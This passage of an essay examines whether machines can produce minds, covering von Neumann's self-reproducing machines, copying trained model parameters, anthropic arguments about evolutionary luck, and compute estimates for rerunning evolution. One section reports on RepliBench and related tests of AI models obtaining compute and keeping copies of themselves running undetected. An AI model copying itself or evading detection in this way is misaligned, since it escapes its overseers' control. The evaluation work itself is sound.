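Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011), in *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*, proved that a line of machines can avoid decline if and only if it starts at the threshold rank ρ. Below ρ, rank falls with every generation. This follows from the definition of rank, because if the lathe could make something of its own rank, its rank would be one higher.

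This makes the threshold exact, but rank only measures how long a line of descendants can continue. A bacterium has full rank, but a car factory doesn't, however sophisticated its products are. So we can't use the theorem to work out how intelligent a mind must be to make its equal, which is what Kelly wanted to know when he asked whether people are intelligent enough to design greater minds.

Kabamba and colleagues also simulated a robot arm that assembles another arm from components. Small errors in placing the parts grew from one generation to the next, until an arm was too inaccurate to build a working successor. When the arm could sense and correct its errors, the decline stopped. So a machine with a perfect plan can still fail to copy itself because it builds slightly less accurately than its parent.

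Von Neumann had made a similar point about brains. He assumed 10¹⁰ neurons that each fire ten times a second for sixty years, or about 2 × 10²⁰ firings in total. If a single failure were fatal, neurons could make no more than about one error in that many firings, and he thought real neurons were much less reliable. Organisms must therefore be able to work around their faults, which his self-reproducing machine could not do.

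### Replicators that evolve and replicators that manufacture

Perfect copying is not always what a designer wants. Taylor and Dorin distinguish three classes of self-replicating machine:

- Standard-replicators make faithful copies of themselves.
- Evo-replicators make copies that vary in ways their own offspring can inherit, so natural selection can improve them.
- Maker-replicators produce goods as well as copies of themselves. One machine on an asteroid could become two, then four, then eight, all of them mining.

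Someone who hopes to evolve an artificial mind needs an evo-replicator, which must make some copying errors. Designers of maker-replicators usually see evolution as a danger, because their machines might develop unexpected abilities and escape their control. Von Neumann's machine is both kinds of replicator, since it can manufacture things and evolve.

The two aims also lead to different designs. Maker-replicators tend to be very complicated, with hundreds of thousands of parts in von Neumann's case. The first evo-replicators had only a few simple parts, and their designers hoped that evolution would supply the rest. Such simple machines are possible because every replicator relies on its surroundings for part of the copying. In *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin explain that a machine can be simpler if its surroundings do more of this work, but it will then work in fewer places.

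A physical machine that copied itself without outside help would need to make all its own parts, which Taylor and Dorin call production closure, and gather all its own raw materials, which they call material closure. They wrote in 2020 that production closure was unsolved for physical machines in general, and that a manufacturing replicator with full material closure was still "a distant dream". A software mind needs neither, as long as people keep making computers for it to run on.

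### Copying what a mind has learned

Like a human parent, von Neumann's machine passes on a description for building its offspring but not what it has learned. If D learned something while operating, the offspring's D would lack it, because the constructor builds that D from the old description.

Designers can avoid this limitation. Taylor and Dorin suggest in *The Next Evolution* that a parent machine could copy its "brain state", including a lifetime of learning, directly into its offspring. They treat this as a research topic for robots, but it is already routine for AI models, because the file that people copy contains the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), some developers release their models' parameters for anyone to modify and pass on.

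In von Neumann's terms, the file is the description. A computer acts as the constructor when it loads the file and runs the model, and as the copier when it duplicates the file. People act as the controller. The copier doesn't interpret what it copies, so people can copy a trained model without understanding it, as they can with Sutton's replicated things.

A copied model also keeps the original's mistakes. Human children have to learn everything from scratch, which is slow, but they can leave out what their parents got wrong. A thousand copies of one model start with the same flaws, so their agreement on an answer is weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people who learned separately.

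### Can AI models copy themselves?

When people copy a model, the model does none of the work. To copy itself without their help, it would have to take over the controller's job by getting access to its own parameters and a computer that can run them, then keeping the new copy running. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the separate skills this requires with a set of tasks called RepliBench.

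On 11 of the 20 RepliBench tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. The UK AI Security Institute found that by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The leading models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining computing power, and struggled to install a copy and keep it running.

The tasks are simpler than what a model would have to do in the world, where it would need to complete several stages in a row undetected. If there were four stages and a model had a 60 per cent chance at each, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions and had no evidence of any model trying to replicate spontaneously. A second set of tests, *SOCK* (2025), also found significant obstacles to sustained self-replication, including trouble retaining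 context and making decisions when several AI agents work together.

These results are more than a year old, and the scores were rising fast. According to Ganglani's (2026) blog post, *Anthropic Warns AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate 2026*, the AI company Anthropic warned in October 2026 that models were getting close to copying themselves onto new hardware and keeping themselves running without a person's help. A developer's warning is weaker evidence than a test, but this one fits the trend in the institute's results.

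### What follows once one mind is software

If a human-level mind existed as ordinary software, people could copy it almost at once, without any new theory or further evolution. This would be true whether engineers had designed the mind, evolved it in a simulation or scanned it from a human brain.

Not every artificial mind could be copied without loss. Suppose Penrose is right that thought depends on quantum processes, and engineers build a device that uses them. An unknown quantum state cannot be copied perfectly, so if what the mind had learned were stored in such states, nobody could duplicate it exactly. People might still build a second device to the same plan and teach it from the beginning.

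The number of copies at work would also depend on the supply of computers. Copying a file is easy, but each running copy needs its own computing power. If one mind took a whole data centre to run, there would be few running copies for some time.

Copying a machine wouldn't make any of the copies more intelligent than the original. A million copies of a good engineer could divide up a large project and finish it much sooner, and together they might solve problems that one alone could not, as human teams do. But more copies would not help if designing a better mind required an idea that none of them could have.

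## Could evolution have been extremely lucky?

If evolution had failed to produce intelligence on Earth, nobody would have been here to notice. This is an observation selection effect. Shulman illustrates it in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* by comparing intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it. Bats and dolphins have it, so it is probably not extremely hard to evolve. We can't infer the same about intelligence from the fact that we have it.

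This is a problem for both versions of the evolutionary argument. In Shulman and Bostrom's extreme scenario, where only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces an intelligent species, our evolution isn't evidence that engineers could design a mind. Repeating evolution's method wouldn't help either, because simulating a single Earth would almost certainly produce no intelligent species.

### What our existence tells us

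Philosophers disagree about what we can infer from the fact that we exist. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two leading approaches with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows these rules, but nobody can see or talk to anyone else. You then learn that your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

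Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from your reference class, the group of observers you count yourself among. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1 per cent of people are if it landed tails. Finding yourself there is therefore a hundred times as likely on heads as on tails, so the probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 100/101.

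The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is usually added to SSA. Under SIA, your existence favours hypotheses on which many observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so you should initially consider tails a hundred times as likely. Learning about your room then favours heads by the same factor, and the two effects cancel.

| | Before you learn your room number | After you learn it is one of the first ten |
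|---|---|---|
| SSA | Heads and tails equally likely | Heads 100 times as likely as tails |
| SSA with SIA | Tails 100 times as likely as heads | Heads and tails equally likely |

The coin example carries over to the question of whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence does not help us decide, because every member of the class comes from a planet where evolution succeeded, whichever hypothesis is true. We can still learn from traits that intelligence doesn't require. If we thought it equally likely that sonar evolves on 1 per cent of planets like ours and that it evolves on all of them, finding it here would make the second hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the first.

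Our existence does rule out a universe where observers would be unlikely to appear anywhere. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, work this out with a method closely related to SSA. If there are N suitable planets and each has a probability p of producing observers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is tiny unless p is at least about 1/N. The observable universe has roughly 10²⁴ stars. If each had one planet with life, and the odds of intelligence were one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ per planet, the chance of any observers at all would be about one in 10⁹⁷⁶. Odds that low are credible only if the whole universe is vastly larger than the part we can see, which some cosmological theories allow. But odds of one in 10²⁰ would be easily compatible with our existence, and they would still be a serious obstacle to repeating evolution on a computer.

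Under SIA, by contrast, our existence strongly favours the hypothesis that intelligence is easy to evolve. If it is easy, there should be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us as in the extreme scenario, and SIA favours the easy hypothesis by that same factor. Almost no ordinary evidence could outweigh this. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all other evidence made hard intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable, someone who accepts SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard.

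SIA counts only observers who see what we see, so it does not favour the easiest possible evolution. We see that our planet took billions of years to produce us and that the sky shows no sign of anyone else. If intelligence always evolved quickly, few observers would see either. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) describes this as an SIA version of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have found no aliens if they should be common. The puzzle is harder because two-thirds of the known Earth-like planets are older than Earth, by two billion years on average, according to Inference's *A Lonely Universe* (2022). Someone who accepts SIA can reply that civilisations are common but rarely travel between stars or last long enough to try.

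### The price of each assumption

Critics of SIA object that it lets people settle scientific questions without looking at the world, which they call the problem of the presumptuous philosopher. Brewer and colleagues find the same problem in another method, which conditions on the existence of someone with exactly your memories. They imagine a woman who has spent her whole life in a jail cell. She has no idea how often life arises on suitable planets, so she starts by treating each order of magnitude as equally likely. The method then makes her 99.9 per cent sure, from her existence alone, that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand.

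SIA also has stranger consequences. Anyone who gives even a small probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. A small suspicion that we live in a computer simulation can also become near certainty, because simulated people could vastly outnumber unsimulated people. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to SIA despite such results, and its defenders may accept them.

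SSA has problems too. Its answers can depend on the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one. If your class in God's Coin Toss contains only people who know they are in the first ten rooms, learning that you are in one of those rooms no longer favours heads. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice stops mattering if researchers use proportions instead of population sizes and a class large enough for the question, but they leave a formal theory for later.

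SSA also supports the Doomsday argument. About fifty billion people have been born so far. If trillions more were still to be born, a randomly chosen person would be unlikely to come this early, so according to the argument, there probably won't be trillions more. The same reasoning would lead the last survivor of a catastrophe to lower their estimate of how many people had ever lived. Brewer and colleagues accept this result and note that such a person would have much better evidence about the past.

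Another response is that our existence is informative despite the selection effect. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) puts the standard argument about the origin of life in terms of probabilities. Given that we are here, life on Earth is certain whether or not life starts easily, so it can't favour either view. According to *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026), Whitmire objects that this confuses what we know now with what a hypothesis predicts. Scientists often test theories against facts they already knew by asking how probable those facts would have been beforehand. Before life began, life on Earth was more probable if life starts easily.

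The objection is right about Earth considered as a particular planet. But we are studying Earth because we live on it, and if it had stayed barren, any observers would have been asking about some other planet. Whitmire's argument therefore works only if we may treat Earth as if someone had picked it before knowing whether it had life, which is close to what the two sides already disagree about.

### Carter's argument from timing

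Since the two assumptions conflict, it helps to look for evidence that doesn't depend so heavily on them. One source is the date of our arrival. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that intelligence had taken about as long to evolve on Earth as the Sun takes to burn out, to within a factor of about two. He could see no reason why the pace of biology should match the life of a star. He considered how long evolution would take, on average, to produce intelligence on a planet like ours if the planet stayed habitable forever:

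- If the average were much shorter than the habitable period, intelligence would usually appear while a planet was young. Earth is not young.
- If the average were about the same as the habitable period, our arrival date would be no surprise. But the average could have been almost anything, so a match would be a large coincidence.
- If the average were much longer, most planets would die before producing intelligence. The rare successes would all have to happen within the habitable period, and many would come late in it.

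Carter concluded that, on average, intelligence takes much longer to evolve than it did on Earth, so intelligent life is rare. Shulman notes that if intelligence had appeared in the first 1 per cent of Earth's habitable period, we would have good evidence that it evolves easily. But it appeared about four-fifths of the way through.

The argument depends on our knowing nothing in advance about the average time intelligence takes to evolve. If biologists found independent reasons to expect it to take a few billion years, the match would no longer be much of a coincidence, and we would have less reason to suppose that we were lucky.

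### Hanson's locks

Carter suggested that evolution had to get through a few hard steps, which are transitions whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. Shulman and Bostrom quote at length a good illustration of these steps by the economist Robin Hanson.

Suppose someone has to open five combination locks in a row by trial and error, without remembering which combinations have failed. The locks have from one to five dials and take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open on average. With unlimited time, we could usually tell which lock was which from how long each one took. But if the person has only one hour for all five, and we hear only about people who succeed, the times look different. In one successful run, they were about 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easiest locks still stand out, but the other three took similar times, even though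 the hardest normally takes a hundred times as long as the easiest of the three. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful runs.

So we can learn very little about how hard a hard step was from how long it took on Earth. But we can learn something about how many hard steps there were, because the gap between the last lock and the end of the hour tends to be about as long as the gaps between the hard locks. A long gap at the end suggests that there were few hard steps.

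Suppose n hard steps must happen within a habitable period of length T, and each has a small, constant chance of happening in any given million years. On planets where every step happens in time, the steps are spread through the period like n points dropped at random. Each point has a t/T chance of landing before time t, so the chance that all n do is (t/T)ⁿ. The average time left after the last step is T/(n + 1).

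If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion of those remain, the fraction of habitable time that has passed (t/T) is 4.4/5.5, or 0.8. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing this early is 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent.

| Hard steps | Successful planets that finish with at least 1.1 billion years left | Average time left (billion years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.75 |
| 4 | 41% | 1.10 |
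| 7 | 21% | 0.69 |
| 12 | 7% | 0.42 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.26 |

Among planets that complete all seven steps, 21 per cent would finish as early as we did. This figure is not the probability that there were seven steps, and it doesn't depend on how hard the steps were. Our arrival date is compatible with seven steps but not with several hundred.

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, describe how estimates of the number of steps have changed. Carter first suggested one or two, when scientists thought life on Earth could last another four billion years. Later climate models cut this to about one billion, and the estimates rose. One researcher got the best fit with four steps, Carter himself moved to five or six, and another researcher found that as many as twelve were plausible.

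The model also limits when the luck could have occurred. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about six million years ago. If there were seven hard steps and the last one has only just happened, the chance that another fell within those six million years is less than 1 per cent. So evolution can't have had a long run of lucky breaks on the way from apes to us, but it could have had one, and the model sets no limit on how improbable that one was.

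Some kinds of luck would not show up in the timing. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but that the first kind to appear keeps out all the others. If only a rare kind can develop into a human-level brain, most planets would never evolve one. On the lucky planets, evolution would still proceed at a normal pace. Shulman and Bostrom admit that Carter's model can't detect a dead end like this.

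Catastrophes also complicate Carter's model, which assumes that a step, once taken, is permanent. An asteroid might wipe out every species that has taken it. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, extend the model to include such setbacks. Where they are common, a planet is more likely to succeed if it gets through the vulnerable steps quickly, before the next disaster. Carter's model would then underestimate the number of hard steps, though Shulman and Bostrom think the effect is modest at plausible rates of catastrophe.

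### How improbable were the steps?

Most work on Carter's model assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead chose a set of transitions and used fossil dates to estimate how long each would normally take. Their fullest version had four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction, and human intelligence. They left out multicellular life because it has evolved more than forty times.

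They first assumed that each waiting time was equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude, from less than a bacterium's division time to 10¹⁹ years. This gave an 18 per cent probability that a planet like Earth has a better than 1 per cent chance of completing all four transitions. Once they added the dates, that probability fell to between 0.03 and 0.3 per cent, depending on when life began.

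The dates have this effect because they rule out fast transitions but not slow ones. If complex cells normally took a million years to evolve, they would not have taken two billion. But if they normally took a trillion years, we would still find that they had evolved in time, since otherwise we wouldn't be here. The waiting times that fit the dates best are close to the ones we observe, but much longer ones dominate the result because the starting range contains so many of them.

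The conclusion depends on how long the researchers thought a transition might take before they looked at the dates. In a version with three transitions, they had to cap the waiting times at about 40 billion years to get even a 10 per cent probability that a planet like Earth has a better than 10 per cent chance of success. They thought this cap was unreasonably low, because a transition might need a precise combination of rare events. If it required N particular outcomes, each with a chance of one half, the odds would shrink as 2⁻ᴺ. But they call their own limit arbitrary. Their work shows that the fossil record does little to rule out extreme luck, but it doesn't show that extreme luck occurred. They add that adopting SIA would reverse their result.

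Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' model leads to a testable prediction. Red dwarf stars are more common than stars like the Sun and can last a trillion years, which gives hard steps far more time to happen. If planets around red dwarfs were as habitable as Earth, nearly all observers should live there. Since we don't, the researchers expect studies to show that something makes those planets less habitable by a factor of more than 10,000.

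Luck in the origin of life would matter less to someone who wants to build a mind than luck in finding a design for a brain, because engineers don't have to create life before they can program a computer. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, calculates odds of about 13 to 1 that life starts quickly in conditions like Earth's, partly from new evidence that the common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago. Brewer and colleagues still think that life could be unlikely to arise despite its early start on Earth.

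### Were there any hard steps?

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in February 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues suggest that there may have been no hard steps. Carter rejected the idea that intelligence evolves quickly because he could think of nothing that would have delayed it on Earth. Mills and colleagues think people may have evolved late simply because Earth couldn't support them earlier. People need at least half of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and fires need nearly 90 per cent of it. The atmosphere reached such levels only about 400 million years ago, when 91 per cent of Earth's history had passed. Complex cells and animals also needed some oxygen, and probably couldn't have evolved in the first half of that history.

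The other main reason for believing in hard steps is that some transitions seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer three explanations that don't involve luck. One is that other lineages made the same transition but died out without a trace. For example, algae and plants photosynthesise with structures that were once free-living bacteria, and biologists long thought that a cell had acquired such a structure only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done it separately, around 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them.

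The first lineage to make a transition may also take up all the available space and keep out later ones, or change the world so much that no other lineage can make the same transition. For example, life probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen, and living things later added large amounts of oxygen to it.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Their alternative also requires the rise of oxygen to have been likely. If it was unlikely, the luck was in geology rather than biology, which would matter a great deal to anyone looking for aliens but very little to an engineer building a mind, who doesn't need to change an atmosphere. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of their model in which intelligence was impossible until there was enough oxygen and animals had moved onto land. This lowered the probability that the odds were extremely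 long, but it stayed above 60 per cent. Since that figure also depends on the wide range they started with, the timing of our arrival does not settle whether there were hard steps.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, accept that there were hard steps but propose a different list, containing only the genetic code and symbolic language. They argue that in both cases a code and the machinery that reads it had to develop together, because neither is useful alone. Cells build the molecules that read DNA by following instructions in the DNA itself. Similarly, a new word is useless to a speaker until listeners understand it. They present this as a conjecture supported by mathematical models. If they are right, engineers can skip the most recent hard step, because people already have language and can give it to their machines.

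### Intelligence that evolved more than once

Our existence guarantees that every step towards human intelligence happened at least once among our ancestors, but it doesn't guarantee that similar abilities evolved in distant relatives. Convergent evolution, in which the same ability appears independently in separate lineages, is therefore evidence that the ability is not extremely hard to evolve, even under SSA.

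The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny, worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows and ravens separated from our line about 300 million years ago, and a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants separated from our line about 100 million years ago. They use tools, have some sense of number, and can recognise themselves in mirrors.

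Complex learning and tool use appear outside our own line, in animals such as crows and octopuses, which we wouldn't expect if these abilities needed enormous luck. So there was probably no extremely hard step between the first nervous systems and animals as clever as crows. Chalmers agrees that octopuses are evidence of this kind, though he doesn't think it settles the matter.

Animals that behave alike may still have very different brains, so it helps to compare how their brains develop. In 2025, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues reported in *Science* that birds and mammals have similar circuits for processing what they sense, but build them from neurons that form at different times and in different parts of the embryo's brain. This suggests that the circuits evolved separately. In the same journal, Zaremba and colleagues reported that birds share most of their types of inhibitory neurons, which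 damp down other cells' activity, with mammals and reptiles. So the circuits seem to have evolved separately, but from some of the same types of cells.

The main weakness of this evidence is that octopuses, crows and humans all inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and nervous systems of that kind may have been very hard to evolve. The ancestor might also have had some less obvious feature that made later intelligence possible. Something similar happened with eyes, which have evolved many times in many forms but all use a family of light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor of animals with eyes already had. If a similar inheritance made brains easy to improve, all the clever animals on Earth would owe their intelligence to a single piece of luck.

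Animal intelligence also might not lead to human intelligence. Octopuses may solve problems with methods that can't be developed much further, just as nobody could have turned Deep Blue into a general intelligence by making it better at chess.

As far as we know, human-level intelligence has appeared only once. This is weaker evidence that it is hard to evolve than it seems, because the first species to reach that level could easily stop others from following, by taking over their habitat or killing them off. Every other human species has disappeared, and ours may have helped to drive out the Neanderthals. Mills and colleagues also point to a review that found no advanced human mental ability without some precursor in other animals. But precursors show only that evolution had something to build on. No other living species has gone from those precursors to human-level intelligence, so we can't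 use convergence to judge how hard that step was.

Shulman concludes that three main possibilities remain. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once simple nervous systems exist. There may be a hard step from animals like crows to people. Or our distant ancestors may have been lucky to have a kind of brain that was easy to extend.

### The verdicts

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but doesn't defeat it. With SIA, the case that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve is very strong. With SSA alone, the evidence is mixed and perhaps moderately supports that view. Convergent evolution and timing count against many of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve, which should make us somewhat more confident that it wasn't. But Shulman and Bostrom accept that, without SIA, what we know is still consistent with extreme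 difficulty.

This reading seems fair. The evidence is strongest for the period between early nervous systems and clever animals, which probably includes much of what an AI designer would want to learn from evolution. It is weakest for the origin of neurons and the last step to human thought.

In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers ranked the evolutionary argument below the one from brain emulation, partly because evolution might have been lucky. Emulation avoids this problem because someone who copies the workings of a finished brain doesn't need to find the design again, so it doesn't matter on how many planets evolution failed to produce one. Emulation has its own difficulties, such as how much detail a copy needs, but our own existence doesn't make them harder to detect.

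### Luck after engineers have working systems

The selection effect applies to evolution's record but not to engineers' record. If AI were impossibly hard, we would still be here to watch every attempt fail. Progress in AI is therefore like sonar in Shulman's comparison, because we could easily have found ourselves in a world without it. When an artificial system learns to do something that only people could do before, that is direct evidence about how hard the ability is for engineers to produce, and we need neither SSA nor SIA to interpret it.

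A design that was extremely hard to find may be easy to copy, test and alter once it exists. Engineers already have systems that can converse and write programs, so they can start from those instead of finding them again by chance.

But the success of language models doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily. Engineers train the models on text that people wrote, and evolution had already produced those people. If language was a hard step, evolution had taken it before engineers built the models. They are good evidence that people can make capable machines, but poor evidence about whether intelligence would evolve on another planet, or in a simulation that began with worms.

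Luck could still matter for abilities that no artificial system has yet. A method that works well up to a point may be a dead end, like a nervous system that can't develop into a human-level brain. Engineers have an advantage over evolution because they can notice they are stuck and try something else, but they may not know how rare the better designs are. If there is a hard step just below human intelligence, machines could match clever animals for a long time without coming close to us. If there is none, Shulman warns, human-level AI might follow animal-level AI with little warning.

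Luck matters most to people who use evolution to estimate how much computing it would take to find a mind from scratch. The natural method is to add up the searching that evolution did on Earth, but if evolution produces a mind on only one planet in a million, the total should also include the searching on the other 999,999. Nobody knows the real fraction.

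## How much searching did evolution do, and must engineers repeat it?

Whether engineers could repeat evolution's search on a computer depends on how large that search was. Researchers have measured it both by the computation needed to imitate it and by the information that selection stored in our genes.

Evolution tested almost none of the possible genomes. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits, and the number of possible genomes of that length has about 1.8 billion digits. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. Evolution must therefore have progressed by improving designs that already worked.

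### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom start their count with nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. Bacteria had evolved a great deal before that, but engineers can use electricity, so they don't have to reinvent how cells get energy. Shulman and Bostrom count neurons rather than animals because testing the candidates usually takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm. To test a brain, a computer would plausibly have to simulate it while it grew, learned and acted.

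The estimate has four steps:

1. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive today. If each had 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, they would have 10²⁴ in total. This is deliberately high, because most small insects may have only a few thousand.
2. Birds, reptiles, mammals, tiny crustaceans and other animals might raise the total to 10²⁵.
3. To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life. That takes as much computing as 10³⁴ neurons at normal speed.
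4. The last step is to multiply by the computing needed for one neuron at normal speed. The unit is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs each second.

The cost of a neuron depends on how much of its detail matters to intelligence, which nobody knows.

| What the computer simulates | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons, treated as units | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
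| Each neuron, very simply | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Each neuron's electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| The electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron | 1.2 to 12 billion | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom print the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The top agrees with the table, but the bottom would require simulating a neuron with a thousandth of an operation per second, far less than any model they list. The low end should apparently be 10³⁴. The error matters a little because they conclude that a century of growth in computing would not be enough, and a century would be about enough to reach the low end they print. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and computing power was growing tenfold about every 6.7 years. At that rate, it would reach about 10³¹ in a century, 10³⁴ in 120 years, and 10⁴⁴ in nearly 190.

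People add little to the total number of neurons. Before farming, there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether, or one ten-millionth of the total. Nearly all the neurons belonged to animals that were not our ancestors. Someone rerunning evolution might still have to include those animals, because it would have been impossible to tell which of the first worms would have intelligent descendants.

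### A speed and a total

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a similar estimate for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. TAI (transformative AI) would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra assumes that our average ancestor had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, performing about 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, so together they would have performed 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons appeared, that adds up to 10⁴¹ FLOP, which Cotra calls the evolution anchor.

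Shulman and Bostrom estimate a speed and Cotra estimates a total, so their figures can't be compared directly. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so a computer would have to run at about 3 × 10³³ FLOP/s to finish Cotra's version of evolution in a year. That is close to the lowest figure in the table, so the two estimates roughly agree if neurons take very little computation to simulate. If neurons need the most detailed model, Shulman and Bostrom's total is tens of billions of times larger than Cotra's.

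According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, the largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. It produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's AI company. By Cotra's figures, evolution used that much computation every fifty seconds, and matching evolution's total would take 200 trillion such runs.

The speed of a data centre, like that of Shulman and Bostrom's simulation, can be measured in operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which is roughly 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At that speed, it would need more than four trillion years to perform 10⁴¹ operations. By November 2026 SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had become the largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, but no data centre is anywhere near large enough to perform that many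 operations in a practical amount of time.

Epoch AI also finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP in about twenty years. But it is hard to see where the chips, money and electricity would come from, so this is more an illustration of how far away 10⁴¹ FLOP is than a forecast.

### What would make the search more expensive

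Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) point out in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* that the amount of work evolution did differs from the amount people would have to do to imitate it. Evolution took place in the physical world, so nobody had to compute how food, weather, predators and bodies behaved. A simulation would have to supply some substitute for that world.

The estimates Ahuja and Schmidt collected for the computation needed to simulate the environment differ enormously. Nuño Sempere's ranges from 5 × 10²⁷ to at least 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which would barely change a total of 10⁴¹. Another writer's estimate, for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule, is 10⁶⁰. If a mind could evolve only in a world that detailed, nobody could repeat the process on a computer.

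Shulman and Bostrom think engineers probably wouldn't need to recreate nature's environment in detail. Nature is probably not the best place to evolve abstract reasoning, and a simpler world that rewards reasoning directly might work better. They also considered putting the evolving programs into robots, so that the real world would supply the physics and engineers wouldn't have to simulate it. But robots operate in real time, so important evolutionary steps might take millions of years.

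Jennifer Lin argues that a simulation also needs a range of possible brain designs comparable to the one evolution explored, and a way to connect each design to senses and limbs. These requirements are harder to quantify. If the programmers choose the range badly, it may contain no human-level design, in which case more computing won't help.

If evolution was lucky to produce intelligence on Earth, the total should also include the computation spent on planets where it failed. One estimate in Ahuja and Schmidt's list adds as much as six orders of magnitude for this, which would raise Cotra's total to 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

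### What engineers could leave out

Natural selection was a very wasteful way to produce intelligence. A better brain can use more energy and take longer to mature, so cleverer animals did not always leave more offspring. Where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Much selection acted on immune systems and the parasites they fight rather than on intelligence. The same lethal mutations kept arising and killing their carriers, and natural selection had no way to predict a mutation's effect from the effects of similar ones.

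Cotra adds that animal populations are as large as their surroundings can feed, and a search for intelligence could probably use far fewer animals. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, because an animal with a slightly better brain may be eaten anyway, so selection needs many trials to pick up a small advantage. An experimenter could instead give each candidate a series of graded puzzles, and might not have to simulate its whole life.

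Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding this waste would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A reduction of 5 would bring Cotra's total down to 10³⁶ FLOP, about two billion times the Grok 4 run. A reduction of 10 would bring it to 10³¹, or twenty thousand times that run, and a reduction of 25 would bring it to 10¹⁶, which a single modern chip could do in seconds. The range is so wide that we can't use the argument from evolutionary algorithms to judge whether evolving a mind is nearly practical or hopeless.

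Existing AI systems are better evidence that engineers can skip most of the search. Cotra's example is AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft. Its training took about 10²³ FLOP, less than a second of evolution's computing. If engineers needed as much computation as evolution for each level of ability, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish. Grok 4's training took less than a minute of evolution's computing, and it can hold a conversation, though it learned from human writing.

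### How much selection can store

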